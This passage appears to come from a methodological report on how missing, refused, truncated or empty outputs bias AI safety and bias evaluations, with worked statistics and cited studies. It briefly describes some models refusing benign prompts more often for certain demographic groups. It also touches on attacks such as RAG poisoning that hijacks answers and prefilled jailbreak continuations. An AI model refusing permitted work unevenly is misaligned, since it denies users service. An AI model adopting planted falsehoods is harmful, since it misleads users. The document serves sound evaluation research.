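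Harm rates by category therefore stay unbiased when the chance of losing a response depends only on the prompt's category. The evaluator in the timeout example could drop the 300 lost prompts and correctly report harm rates of 2% for short prompts and 12% for long ones. The pooled rate would be biased, because the remaining prompts no longer have the mix of short and long prompts that the evaluator set out to test.

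The same principle covers some cases where a feature is missing because of its own value. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* gives the example of a regression on complete cases that can still be valid even though whether people report their income depends on how much they earn. Similarly, human raters in an evaluation might score how dangerous each prompt is but skip the most dangerous ones. If skipping depends only on the prompt's danger and not on the system's response, the complete cases still show correctly how harm varies with danger. However, they would understate the overall harm rate if the dangerous prompts produce the most harm.

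Odds ratios can survive even when the losses depend directly on the outcome. Let *p* be the true harm rate, *r*₁ the share of harmful outcomes that the evaluator gets to see, and *r*₀ the share of harmless ones. The odds of harm among the recorded outcomes are then

*a*/(1 − *a*) = (*r*₁/*r*₀) × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The losses multiply the odds by a constant. If two models lose outcomes in the same way, the constant cancels when the evaluator divides one model's odds by the other's. Bartlett and colleagues note that this is the main reason medical researchers use odds ratios in case-control studies, which select people by whether they have the disease.

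Suppose the filter that deletes 80% of harmful outputs also screens a second model, which writes 200 harmful outputs per 1,000 prompts instead of 100.

| | First model | Second model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate, all outputs | 10% | 20% | 2.25 |
| Harm rate among outputs that pass the filter | 2.2% | 4.8% | 2.25 |

Both harm rates are far too low, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 2.6, but the odds ratio is exactly right. A developer comparing two versions of a model behind the same filter could rely on the odds ratio.

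Comparisons between providers are riskier because each provider has its own filter. If the second model's filter deleted 90% of its harmful outputs instead of 80%, the observed odds ratio would fall to 1.125, and the models would look almost equally harmful. Bartlett and colleagues show that the odds ratio is generally biased when the chance of losing an output depends jointly on the model and on whether the output is harmful. The exception is when the chance of recording an output is the product of two parts, one that depends only on the model and one that depends only on the output's harmfulness. That could happen if one provider's API has more random failures and both models' outputs go to the same judge, which sometimes declines to grade harmful text.

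*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of whether language models imitate the politics of the personas they are given, found that many of Gemini's responses discussed the issue at length without stating the rating the researchers needed. Raising the token limit from 15 to 150 in a diagnostic test did not help, so the cause was not simply truncation. Ratings were missing for 47% of conservative personas and 37% of liberal ones. This difference would bias the estimated effect of ideology only if the losses were related to the ratings. The complete-case estimate of the effect was 1.06, but a matched analysis gave 0.90. The researchers decided that matching could not resolve the problem and left Gemini out of all the analyses that used these personas.

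The treatment under study can also cause responses to go missing. *JudgeSense* reworded the instructions to a judge, and the new wording sometimes changed whether the judge answered at all. Comparing the verdicts under two wordings then means comparing two differently selected sets of items, much like comparing two systems when each is scored only on the prompts it answered.

### Why a larger run does not help

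The error *m*(*a* − *b*) does not depend on the number of prompts. Sending ten times as many prompts reduces the random error, but if the cause of the missing outcomes is the same, it also produces ten times as many of them and leaves *m*, *a* and *b* unchanged.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, writes the error of an incomplete sample in a form that makes the causes easier to separate:

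error = ρ × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ.

Here *f* is the share of cases with a recorded outcome, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome over all cases, and ρ is the correlation between having a recorded outcome and the outcome itself. In the running example with *b* at 30%, ρ is −1/3, the square root is 0.5 and σ is 0.3. Their product is −0.05, the same 5-point underestimate as before. An evaluator can reduce the error by recovering missing outcomes, which raises *f*, or by making missingness less correlated with harm, which brings ρ closer to zero.

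A larger run can make the problem worse by making a wrong answer look certain. With 1,000 prompts, the reported 5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.5% to 6.5%. The gap between 5% and the second system's 7% falls just short of statistical significance, treating the runs as independent samples, so a careful reader would not put much weight on the ranking. With 100,000 prompts and the same pattern of losses, the interval narrows to about 4.8% to 5.2% and the gap becomes highly significant, but if *b* is 30%, the true rate is still 10% and the ranking is still backwards.

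Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng applied the identity to survey data from the 2016 US presidential election and found that a very large sample was only about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400 people, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size.

Official records made the bias in surveys of Covid-19 vaccination unusually clear. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a survey run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000. By May 2021 the Facebook survey overestimated the share of US adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points and the Census survey by 14. Sampling error at those sizes is a fraction of a point. AI evaluators rarely have comparable records to check their results against, so a bias of the same size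 in a harm rate could easily go unnoticed.

### What tests for MCAR can establish

Evaluators can often show that losses are not MCAR. Hughes and colleagues recommend checking whether recorded features predict which values are missing. If 15% of chemistry prompts and 2% of fraud prompts lost their outcome, the losses are not completely at random. There are also formal tests, such as Little's 1988 chi-square test, in which a high value is evidence against MCAR.

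*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests whether language models act on what they know about their own weaknesses. One experiment measured how often models attempted a task in a weak subject and got it wrong, with and without an outside system that routed those tasks elsewhere. API failures removed 28% of the task components. Wang tested whether failures to obtain or read a response were associated with features such as model, subject, difficulty and response length, and concluded that the responses were not missing completely at random (MCAR). On complete cases, routing cut the failure rate by 72.9% on average. Under the harsh assumption that every missing response was incorrect, the reduction was still 55.5%. Reweighting by recorded features left it at 72.9%. The size of the reduction therefore depends on what the missing responses contained, which cannot be determined from the recorded features.

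Passing a test for MCAR is much weaker evidence than failing one. Berrett and Samworth (2022), in *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random*, prove that no test can detect certain departures from MCAR, however much data it has. In their simple example, someone draws numbers from a bell curve centred on zero and records only those that are not negative. The result looks exactly like a dataset of non-negative numbers that lost a random half of its values, although whether each number was lost depended entirely on its value.

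Their general result is that a test can detect a departure from MCAR only if the distributions seen under different patterns of missingness could not all have come from a single population. A typical safety evaluation log contains some prompts with features and a verdict, and others with features alone. The two groups share only the features, so a test for MCAR on that log can only compare the features of the lost and kept prompts. If those match, the log is equally consistent with a *b* of 5% and a *b* of 30%, and no statistical test can distinguish them.

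MAR is even harder to check than MCAR. It allows the features of lost and kept prompts to differ, so comparing those features can refute MCAR but not MAR. Hughes and colleagues advise researchers that they must rely on their knowledge of the subject, because observed data cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) gives a partial exception, in which a test can refute one form of MAR when at least two variables have missing values, though no test can verify it.

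An evaluator could use this by running two judges that each fail on some outputs. Under that form of MAR, among outputs with the same recorded features, the first judge's verdicts should not depend on whether the second judge returned one. If the first judge labels as harmful 30% of these outputs where the second judge failed and 5% where it succeeded, the assumption is wrong. An evaluator with a single judge and one verdict per output cannot run this check.

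Significance levels can also mislead. Bartlett and colleagues warn that a small study may miss a strong relationship between missingness and a variable, while a large study may find a significant relationship too slight to matter. They add that associations can cancel out, making a harmful missingness mechanism look harmless. The size of a difference and its uncertainty are more informative than whether *p* falls below 0.05.

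*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tests systems that answer questions using passages retrieved from a collection of documents. An attacker plants several differently worded passages that support the same false answer, and the benchmark measures how often the system adopts that answer, called a hijack. In one run, GPT-4o-mini faced the attack on 2,982 questions, and 271 of the responses (9.1%) were still missing because of API errors after attempts to rerun them. The hijack rate on the remaining 2,711 questions was 19.2%.

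Lee and Kim could not know how the model would have answered the 271 lost questions under attack. The model had answered all of them in the clean condition, without planted passages, so they compared its accuracy there on the lost and kept questions. It had answered 38.4% of the lost questions correctly and 39.5% of the kept ones, which is no evidence of a difference (chi-square test, *p* = 0.78). The lost questions were apparently not much harder or easier than the rest.

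A high *p*-value does not show that the groups are the same. With only 271 lost questions, the 1.1-point difference has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the lost questions could have been several points harder or easier. More importantly, clean accuracy is a stand-in for the missing outcome. Two questions can be equally easy without planted passages but differ in how often an attack succeeds, and the planted text itself could have contributed to the errors. Lee and Kim call their check "necessary but not sufficient", although elsewhere in the paper they describe the errors as MCAR without qualification.

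GPT-4o-mini had also faced the attack with a different retrieval method, in a run with no remaining API errors. Comparing hijack rates in that run between the 271 lost questions and the others would have been a closer check, because that outcome is much more like the missing one. The overall rate would probably not have changed much in this case, because *m* is small. Every 10-point difference in hijack rate between the lost and kept questions moves the overall rate by only 0.9 points. In the running example, where 20% of outcomes are missing, the same difference would move the harm rate over all prompts by 2 points, enough to erase the first system's apparent lead.

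## What is lost when refusals are filtered out?

Bias audits compare what a model writes about different groups of people. Evaluators often delete refusals before scoring because a reply such as "I can't assist with that request" contains almost nothing a bias measure can score. But if the model refuses prompts about one group more often than prompts about another, deleting the refusals removes that difference from the data. The audit's results can then be accurate for the remaining answers but omit a large inequality in how the model treats the two groups.

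Researchers have known about unequal refusals for some time. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) gave non-toxic prompts to Meta's Llama models and found that safety training reduced helpfulness more for some demographic groups than for others. They call this a quality-of-service harm, meaning that some people get a worse product.

### What the filter removes

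*Refusal Is Not Scored*, by Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, measures what a refusal filter removes from an audit. The prompts describe an American or a North Korean with a current or past mental health condition. A "declarative" dataset asks how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to this person, and an "operational" dataset asks what action to take on matters such as housing assistance. Each dataset has 360 responses, 120 each from three small open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral). The filter catches any response that contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or has fewer than 50 characters.

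Llama produced all 154 confirmed refusals, and Gemma and Mistral produced none. Llama's refusals divided by nationality as follows.

| Dataset | North Korean prompts refused | American prompts refused | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
| Operational | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

In the operational dataset, the filter leaves 27 Llama answers about Americans and 2 about North Koreans. Two answers are too few to show much about how Llama treats North Koreans, and pooling the three models' answers hides how few there are.

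The operational ratio also depended on how the search pattern handled apostrophes. Twenty of Llama's refusals to North Korean prompts contained "can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the original pattern included only the straight one. The filter therefore counted those 20 refusals as ordinary answers, which cut the North Korean refusal count from 58 to 38 and the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15. An audit with that bug would have reported almost no difference in refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, normalises Unicode characters before it searches for refusal phrases. This may not catch every such case, because the standard normalisation forms leave curly apostrophes unchanged, so the pattern should include both kinds.

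### Putting the refusals back

An obvious fix is to score every output, including refusals. Kashif and colleagues tried this with seven instruments. Two of them, Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex, count matches with a list of words. One, toxic-bert, is a classifier trained on toxic comments. The other four are language models used as judges: Llama 3.1, Mistral and two sizes of Gemma 3.

Several instruments had already found a nationality gap in the answers alone. The Llama judge, for example, flagged declarative answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. If the instruments could detect unequal refusals, including the refusals should have widened the gap.

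| Instrument | Refusals flagged: declarative / operational | Declarative ratio: answers only → with refusals | Operational ratio: answers only → with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 1.6% / 3.3% | 2.16 → 1.95 | 0.98 → 0.81 |
| Llama judge | 14.3% / 8.8% | 2.38 → 2.03 | 6.19 → 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 1.6% / 0% | 4.96 → 3.78 | Undefined (nothing flagged) |
| HurtLex | 100% / 100% | 0.79 → 1.18 | 0.92 → 1.50 |

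Restoring the refusals narrowed the gap on every instrument in the table except HurtLex, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared better treated. Arithmetic explains most of this change. The declarative dataset has 180 responses per nationality, of which 137 were answers for North Koreans and 160 for Americans. If an instrument flags no refusals, restoring them raises both denominators to 180 and leaves the numerators unchanged. The ratio of the two flag rates then falls to 137/160, or 86%, of its earlier value. For the Llama judge, the ratio would fall from 2.38 to 2.04, almost exactly what the researchers found.

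HurtLex's ratios moved in the right direction by accident. Its software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list of hurtful words, so every refusal matched. Deleting that entry lowered the ratios with refusals included to 0.77 and 0.97. The other three instruments could not distinguish the groups. toxic-bert flagged no refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged most responses of any kind.

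The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals as possible harms, and in 10 of those its explanation cited the refusal itself as unequal service. But its explanations also cited refusals of American prompts as unequal service. The judge was given one response at a time, so it could not detect which nationality Llama refused more often. A more accurate judge, or a panel of judges, would have the same problem if each was given only one response at a time.

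Instruments designed to detect biased language predictably miss refusals, but simply counting refusals by nationality reveals the disparity. The experiment is useful in practice because it shows that removing the filter does not solve the problem and gives the evaluator a more reassuring number than before. Counting a refusal as harmless makes sense when estimating how often a product gives out dangerous material, but in a bias audit the refusal itself may be the unfair treatment.

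### How far the evidence goes

The disparity comes from a compressed version of a single 8-billion-parameter model, and Kashif and colleagues do not claim to know how common it is. North Korea is also an awkward test case because Llama may have refused some requests on account of international sanctions, which would make those refusals a legal precaution rather than a judgment about nationality. The researchers suggest repeating the test with groups that do not raise this problem. One person checked the declarative refusals by hand. Nobody individually checked 90 of the 91 operational ones, although every declarative match that began with a refusal phrase had proved genuine.

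Other studies have found similar disparities, so the result is probably not a quirk of these prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, including the same version of Llama. On benign prompts from a hate-speech benchmark, Llama refused 8.6% overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. *VISTA* (2026) covers models that describe pictures of people. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian subjects and 49.1% for Middle Eastern ones, and Qwen2-VL's refusal rates ranged from 35.4% for Black subjects to 50.8% for Asian ones. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Large disparities therefore seem to occur mainly in models that refuse often, and an average over many models could easily hide them.

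### Refusals that protect and refusals that exclude

A higher refusal rate for one group can mean worse treatment or better protection, depending on the prompts. In the Cambridge study, Llama refused to answer some questions about housing and work, so a higher refusal rate meant less help. When the prompts are requests for abuse of a group, refusals protect that group, so groups with lower refusal rates are worse off.

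Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied refusals of harmful requests. They wrote 800 templates, such as a request for a blog post arguing that some group does not deserve good schools, and filled each with 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tested Gemini at two safety-filter settings. Only the group's name changes within a template, so the rest of the request cannot explain a difference in refusals between groups.

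Among religions, all the models refused requests to attack Jews and Muslims most often and Taoists least often. Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among the least refused. Every model except GPT-4o complied least with requests to attack transgender people and most with requests to attack men or women. The mix of responses differed significantly between groups in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and attribute; the exception was gender in GPT-4o. A harm rate calculated only from answered prompts would miss most of these differences, because it excludes the refusals that protect some groups more than others.

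Khorramrouz and Levy also separated full compliance from "partial refusal", in which the model writes the abusive text but adds a disclaimer. On 500 responses that two people checked, the automatic labels had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of about 98% for full refusals but only about 55% for compliance and partial refusal. The two people also often disagreed with each other about partial refusals. The group differences in full refusal are therefore credible, but those in partial refusal are too uncertain to rely on.

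The models in that study are now old, but Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, found similar patterns in a partly newer set. They asked five models for jokes and swapped the teller and the target. On average, four of the models refused 71% of requests for an American's joke about a Chinese person, but 41% of requests for a Chinese person's joke about an American. The fifth model, Grok 4, mostly showed much smaller differences.

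Al Hasan and Biswas avoid the ambiguity by reporting refusals of benign prompts separately from unsafe answers to harmful ones. Across their 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.03). With so few models, a moderate correlation in either direction is possible, but neither rate can substitute for the other. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.7% of benign prompts on one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones.

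Al Hasan and Biswas also correct for differences in the mix of prompts that mention each group. If a benchmark mentions one group mainly in hateful prompts, the model will refuse more often for that group even if the group's identity doesn't affect its refusals. They therefore recalculate each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same mix of benign and harmful prompts. The correction was as large as 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 for Teuken, a European model. Khorramrouz and Levy's templates avoid the problem by design.

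### Reporting two outcomes

Kashif and colleagues recommend that audits report the refusal rate for each group alongside the bias in the content of the answers. Evaluators already have the counts, so this takes little extra work. The researchers contrast this with another group's proposal to steer the model past its refusals and score what it then writes. Steering shows what the model would say if it did not refuse, but it doesn't measure the service that users actually get.

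Refusal rates and the content of answers can point in opposite directions. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts stated the user's race or nationality, and others gave the instruction in African American English or Singaporean English. One model, Qwen, never refused. The other, Gemma 3 12B, failed to complete the sentence for 630 of about 2,200 prompts when the user claimed to be Black, but for only 116 when the instruction was in African American English. Compared with answers to white users, answers were slightly less negative for users who said they were Black and slightly more negative for those who wrote in dialect. That shift was only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the difference in refusals matters far more here, and an audit of the answers alone would have found only the small effect.

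Counting refusals requires defining them. Of the 1,743 failures in that study, only 38 were explicit refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Haq and Saldías count both because the user gets no completion either way. This is reasonable, although the prompts were sentence fragments and Gemma may sometimes have misinterpreted them. The definition changes the conclusion, since explicit refusals alone were most common for users who said they were white.

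Some responses are neither refusals nor plain answers. In the declarative data, 28 of 160 answers about Americans began with a disclaimer that the model is an AI, compared with 8 of 137 answers about North Koreans. Disclaimers were more common for Americans, while refusals were more common for North Koreans, so counting disclaimers and refusals together would partly cancel both differences. Kashif and colleagues suggest a third category for answers that follow a disclaimer.

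Disclosing excluded refusals is better than dropping them silently, but it does not correct the results for the remaining responses. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) compared GPT-5's completions of sentences about women and men. They excluded refusals, which made up 11.52% of the completions about women and 0.59% of those about men. In a footnote, they report both figures, warn that the remaining completions about women are a self-selected sample, and call the measured gender differences lower bounds. Calling them lower bounds requires assuming that the refused completions would have been more harmful than the ones GPT-5 wrote. That may be true, but the study has no data on what the refused completions would have contained.

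### Comparing only what both groups received

Differences between a model's answers to two groups are hard to interpret when the model answers different questions for each group. *Framing the Narrative*, the study of political mimicry, had this problem. It gave each model a short biography of the user, followed by a survey question, and measured how far the answers for liberal and conservative users differed on a five-point scale. Llama 4 Scout initially refused 13.5% of the time for conservative users and 3.1% for liberal ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5% and 16.2% of the time. These gaps in refusal rates are themselves a political difference, and the study reports the rates separately from the stance results.

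To check whether the missing answers distorted the stance results, the researchers kept a question only where the model gave a usable rating to both a liberal and a conservative user who were otherwise identical. Both averages therefore covered the same questions and the same kinds of people.

| Model | Liberal–conservative gap, all usable answers | Gap, matched answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.12 | 1.08 |
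| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.06 | 0.90 |

Matching barely changed the results for Llama and Claude, even though it discarded 14% and 21% of their comparisons. For Gemini, which withheld ratings from conservative users more often than from liberal ones, the gap shrank by 15%. At least that much of the original estimate came from comparing different sets of questions and users. The matched figure is fairer, but it covers only cases where Gemini gave both users a rating, and its answers in other cases could follow a different pattern.

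Most of Gemini's missing ratings were discussions without a number, not refusals. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports the same pattern in the same model. Its software flagged 121 responses as refusals, but in 118 of them the model gave a real answer and only declined to rate the moral question on a numerical scale. Filtering out such responses discards text that an evaluator could still score. *Framing the Narrative* already had a way to score such text, since it used a panel of three language models to rate the political stance of free-text answers to its other questions.

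## What happens when outputs are truncated, empty or lost to errors?

In the running example, 120 of the 1,000 prompts produce truncated or empty output. How many of these would have been harmful if completed depends on what stopped each one.

| Event | What the evaluator loses | Likely error in the harm rate over all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The limit stops an answer before its harmful part | The harm | Too low |
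| The limit stops an answer before a closing refusal or correction | The retraction | Too high, if the judge would have given credit for it |
| Hidden reasoning uses up the limit | The whole answer | Too low, if the evaluator counts blanks as harmless |
| The judge reads only the start of a long answer | Whatever comes later | Too low, if the harm comes late |
| The evaluator records a server error as a refusal | The whole answer | Too low |

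Truncated outputs are only sometimes missing data. If a product cuts off replies at 300 tokens, the evaluator should judge the fragment as it stands, because users receive the same one. But most chat users can ask a model to continue, so a limit that exists only in the test removes text they could have obtained.

### Where the limit falls

A short limit on reply length can hide a lot of harm. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared small chat models with the compressed copies that run on phones and laptops, and stopped every reply at 128 tokens. In one test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue, to see how easily it would abandon a refusal. For Qwen2.5-3B, a judge model labelled 21.1% of the replies harmful. Kaya, who labelled replies without knowing which copy had written them, put the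 figure at 38.3%.

Much of the gap comes from the limit, which cut off 85% of the compressed copy's replies. Many of these opened with something like a refusal and ended around when the model began to comply. The judge tended to count a reply only if the text itself contained harmful content, whereas Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Their labels differed on 27.9% of truncated replies and 12.9% of the rest. Neither set of labels can establish what the model would have written next, so the 38.3% is partly a forecast.

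The token limit affected the differences between the original models and their compressed copies less than it affected the rates themselves. On a subset of 150 prompts, tripling the limit to 384 tokens changed the estimated increase in harmful replies from 4.0 to 6.0 percentage points. For another model, tested on jailbreak prompts, the compressed copy complied 10.7 points less often at either limit. When a limit affects two systems about equally, the difference between them can be roughly right even if both rates are too low.

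Other safety studies that vary output length disagree on whether longer outputs are safer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Output Length Effect on DeepSeek-R1's Safety in Forced Thinking*, tested a reasoning model with limits of 256, 512 and about 8,000 tokens. Shorter outputs generally received worse safety scores, and the researchers suggest that longer ones gave the model room to add disclaimers and correct itself. But for attacks that used ciphers or several languages, safety scores fell as outputs grew past 512 tokens. The researchers work for a company that sells AI safety tools, scored the outputs with the company's own judge and published charts without a table of figures, so the size of either effect is unclear. A 256-token limit may also stop a reasoning model before it reaches its answer, in which case the short and long outputs are not really comparable.

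*TrustLDM* (2026) tests diffusion language models, which fill in a block of blank positions instead of writing from left to right. The evaluator sets the block's length in advance. The share of harmful outputs rose from about 1% with 128 or 256 positions to about 14% with 1,024. When the attacker also placed text after the block, the share peaked at about 512 positions and then dropped sharply, largely because the longest outputs were repetitive or nonsensical. The length setting changes even the beginning of the output, so an evaluator cannot treat a short output as the opening of a longer one.

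A tight output limit doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate either. *Exploring the Secondary Risks of Large Language Models* (2025) capped outputs at 128 tokens, and its strongest attack still succeeded 69% of the time against GPT-4o.

The judge may have a shorter token limit than the model. In the jailbreak tests of *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the models could write up to 16,384 tokens, but the classifier that labelled their responses received at most 1,024 tokens of the visible answer. The judge can therefore miss the later part of a long answer even when the model finished normally and its log shows no truncation.

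Evaluators have no common standard for any of this. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), some studies fix the number of tokens the model generates, while others fix the number the judge reads. The paper recommends letting the model finish its response and judging all of it, because this is closest to how people use chat systems. That is a good default, except for products that have their own limit on response length.

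### Blank answers from reasoning models

A reasoning model that reaches its output limit while still reasoning returns no answer, not even a partial one. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a study of text generation from curated documents, 42 of 234 first attempts (17.9%) were empty. Longer and noisier prompts made the model reason for longer, and so made it more likely to reach the limit. Jailbreak prompts are often long and convoluted, so a tight limit could produce more empty outputs on them than on plain requests. An evaluator who counted those outputs as harmless would then underestimate how well the attack works.

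Counting empty outputs as safe is even more dangerous in a monitor that screens other systems' inputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gave reasoning models a 16-token limit for this job. The models used all 16 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so counting empty outputs as safe would have let every attack through.

Default settings can leave many answers incomplete. *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of how language and national identity affect models' answers, got complete answers from GLM-5.1 about 23% of the time and from MiniMax M2.7 about 80% of the time. The researchers then turned off reasoning for both models and raised MiniMax's limit. Completion rates rose to about 95% and 99%, but the changes also altered the systems under test. A safety evaluator who did the same would learn how harmful the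 models are without reasoning, which may differ from how they behave for users who leave it on.

Raising the limit while leaving reasoning on avoids that problem, and a controlled test measured how it affects scores. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell when it has enough information to act, when it should ask a question and when it must propose relaxing a constraint, in tasks such as choosing an apartment for a group or scheduling a meeting. The benchmark does not measure harm, but it records truncation unusually carefully. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same 360 tasks with limits of 2,048 and 3,072 tokens, which covered hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer.

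| Token limit | Empty answers | Correct, out of all 360 tasks | Correct, out of non-empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 50 | 289 (80.3%) | 93.2% |
| 3,072 | 21 | 309 (85.8%) | 91.2% |

With the larger output limit, the model got 20 more tasks right, and accuracy over all tasks rose by 5.6 points. An evaluator who dropped the empty answers would have seen accuracy fall by 2 points. A change that small could be chance, since some answers varied between runs and 16 correct decisions became incorrect under the larger limit. But a complete-case score can also fall because fewer answers are missing, if the tasks that exhausted the smaller limit were harder than average and the larger limit adds them to the score.

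### Harder tasks run out of room first

*The Coupling Tax* (2026) gives a simple way to describe truncation by a token limit. Let *L* be the number of tokens a model would generate for a prompt if nothing stopped it, and let *T* be the limit. The truncation rate is

P(*L* > *T*).

If an evaluator drops truncated outputs, the error in the measured harm rate is *m*(*a* − *b*), where *m* is the share of outputs that were truncated, *a* is the harm rate among finished outputs, and *b* is the harm rate among truncated ones. Refusals tend to be short, so *b* is probably larger than *a* in most safety tests.

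*The Coupling Tax* ran 1,319 school mathematics questions with a 512-token limit. The model was right on 99.0% of the questions it finished and 31.8% of those it did not. Part of this gap exists because the limit cut off the answer, so it does not show that the model would have got the unfinished questions wrong with more tokens. Only a run with a higher limit can separate the effect of truncation from the difficulty of the questions.

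The main run of *Ask, Relax, or Act?* provides better evidence that losses increase with difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B received 8,640 tasks, and only 185 responses (2.1%) were still truncated after retries, some with higher limits. However, these losses were very unevenly distributed.

| Problem size | Tasks | Truncated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,880 | 1 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 2,880 | 35 | 1.22% |
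| 8 | 2,880 | 149 | 5.17% |

Truncation also varied by type of task. Problems about allocating objects to people accounted for 115 of the 185 truncations, and meeting scheduling for 5. Li and colleagues warn against treating the completed responses as an unbiased replacement for the full set.

They report each score in three ways. The full-denominator score counts truncated responses as failures, the complete-only score excludes them, and the upper bound counts them all as correct. They calculate all three for single decisions, for matched pairs where the model must get both right, and for groups of six where it must get all six right.

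| Unit scored | Full denominator | Complete only | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decisions | 83.5% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Matched pairs | 70.1% | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| Groups of six | 34.9% | 38.7% | 36.5% |

For single decisions, the method changes the score by at most about 2 points. For groups of six, the complete-only score is higher than the upper bound, which assumes every truncated response was perfect. Truncation affected 144 of the 1,440 groups, and the complete-only score excludes all of them. Yet 120 of these groups had failed whatever the missing response contained, because the model had already made a mistake on another task.

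Evaluators can easily make the same mistake when testing agents if they discard every incomplete run. If an agent does something harmful at step 5 and the run crashes at step 12, the harm has already happened, and discarding the run removes it from the results.

The share of truncated outputs can be far higher than 2%. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), fixed limits truncated 65% of responses on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 57% on MedQA, a medical one. The paper recommends setting limits so that truncation stays below 5%. That target is sensible for accuracy tests but loose for harm rates, which are often small. If 5% of outputs are truncated and 5% of the rest are harmful, the true harm rate over all prompts could be as high as 9.75%.

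### One model can account for most of the losses

A low overall failure rate can hide one model that fails far more often than the others. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about language and literature. Of the 4,012 responses, 41 were blank, and human assessors gave each of those zero. One model produced 22 of the blanks. Restricting the comparison to questions that every model had answered changed no score by more than 1.3 percentage points and left the top eight models in the same places.

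They then ran reworded versions of most of the questions, which produced 36,227 responses, of which 860 (2.4%) were failures.

| Model | Failures out of 2,131 responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B Reasoning | 757 | 35.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 2.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29 | 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 27 | 1.3% |
| Each of the other 13 models | 0 | 0% |

Whether Ministral Reasoning ranks above or below its sibling Ministral Instruct depends on how failures are scored. With failures scored as zero, Reasoning got 19.3% of the available marks and Instruct got 27.9%. With failures dropped, Reasoning got 29.8% and Instruct got 28.3% on the same questions. The second comparison slightly favours Reasoning if it failed on the harder rewordings, because its average leaves out the versions on which it failed, while Instruct's includes them all. Reasoning's failed records contained token identifiers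 but no readable answer. Scoring them as zero is fair if the model generated unusable output, but not if the software failed to turn valid tokens into text.

The 47 failures from Claude Fable 5 have a clearer cause. The logs show content filtering in every case, so Foster and colleagues attribute them to safety guardrails. The zeros therefore reflect the product, including its guardrails, rather than the model's understanding of literature. The same model also returned six blank responses in the original run, one of them to a request to analyse a nonsense sentence. No reason was recorded for these. Filtering is plausible, but the researchers could not confirm it.

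*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) instead leaves failures out of every score and lists them separately, whether the call returned nothing or the scoring software could not read the reply. The benchmark has 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, each posed with and without the text of the rule, and reports results for 28 models.

Of the 7,952 combinations of model, question and condition, 38 have no score. Epstein removed 28 after discovering that one question included an outdated rule. The other ten were lost to six unreadable replies, three timeouts and one rate-limit error.

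Excluding the unreadable replies is debatable, because Epstein describes them as real model behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, twice gave an answer followed by a corrected one, which the software could not parse. The standard scorers in Inspect would mark such replies as incorrect. Epstein reports that doing so would lower Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 82.2% to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 74.3% to 73.7%. Neither change matters much, since the benchmark cannot statistically separate its five highest-scoring models on the main API route, which include Fable 5. Publishing both figures lets readers check how much the exclusions matter.

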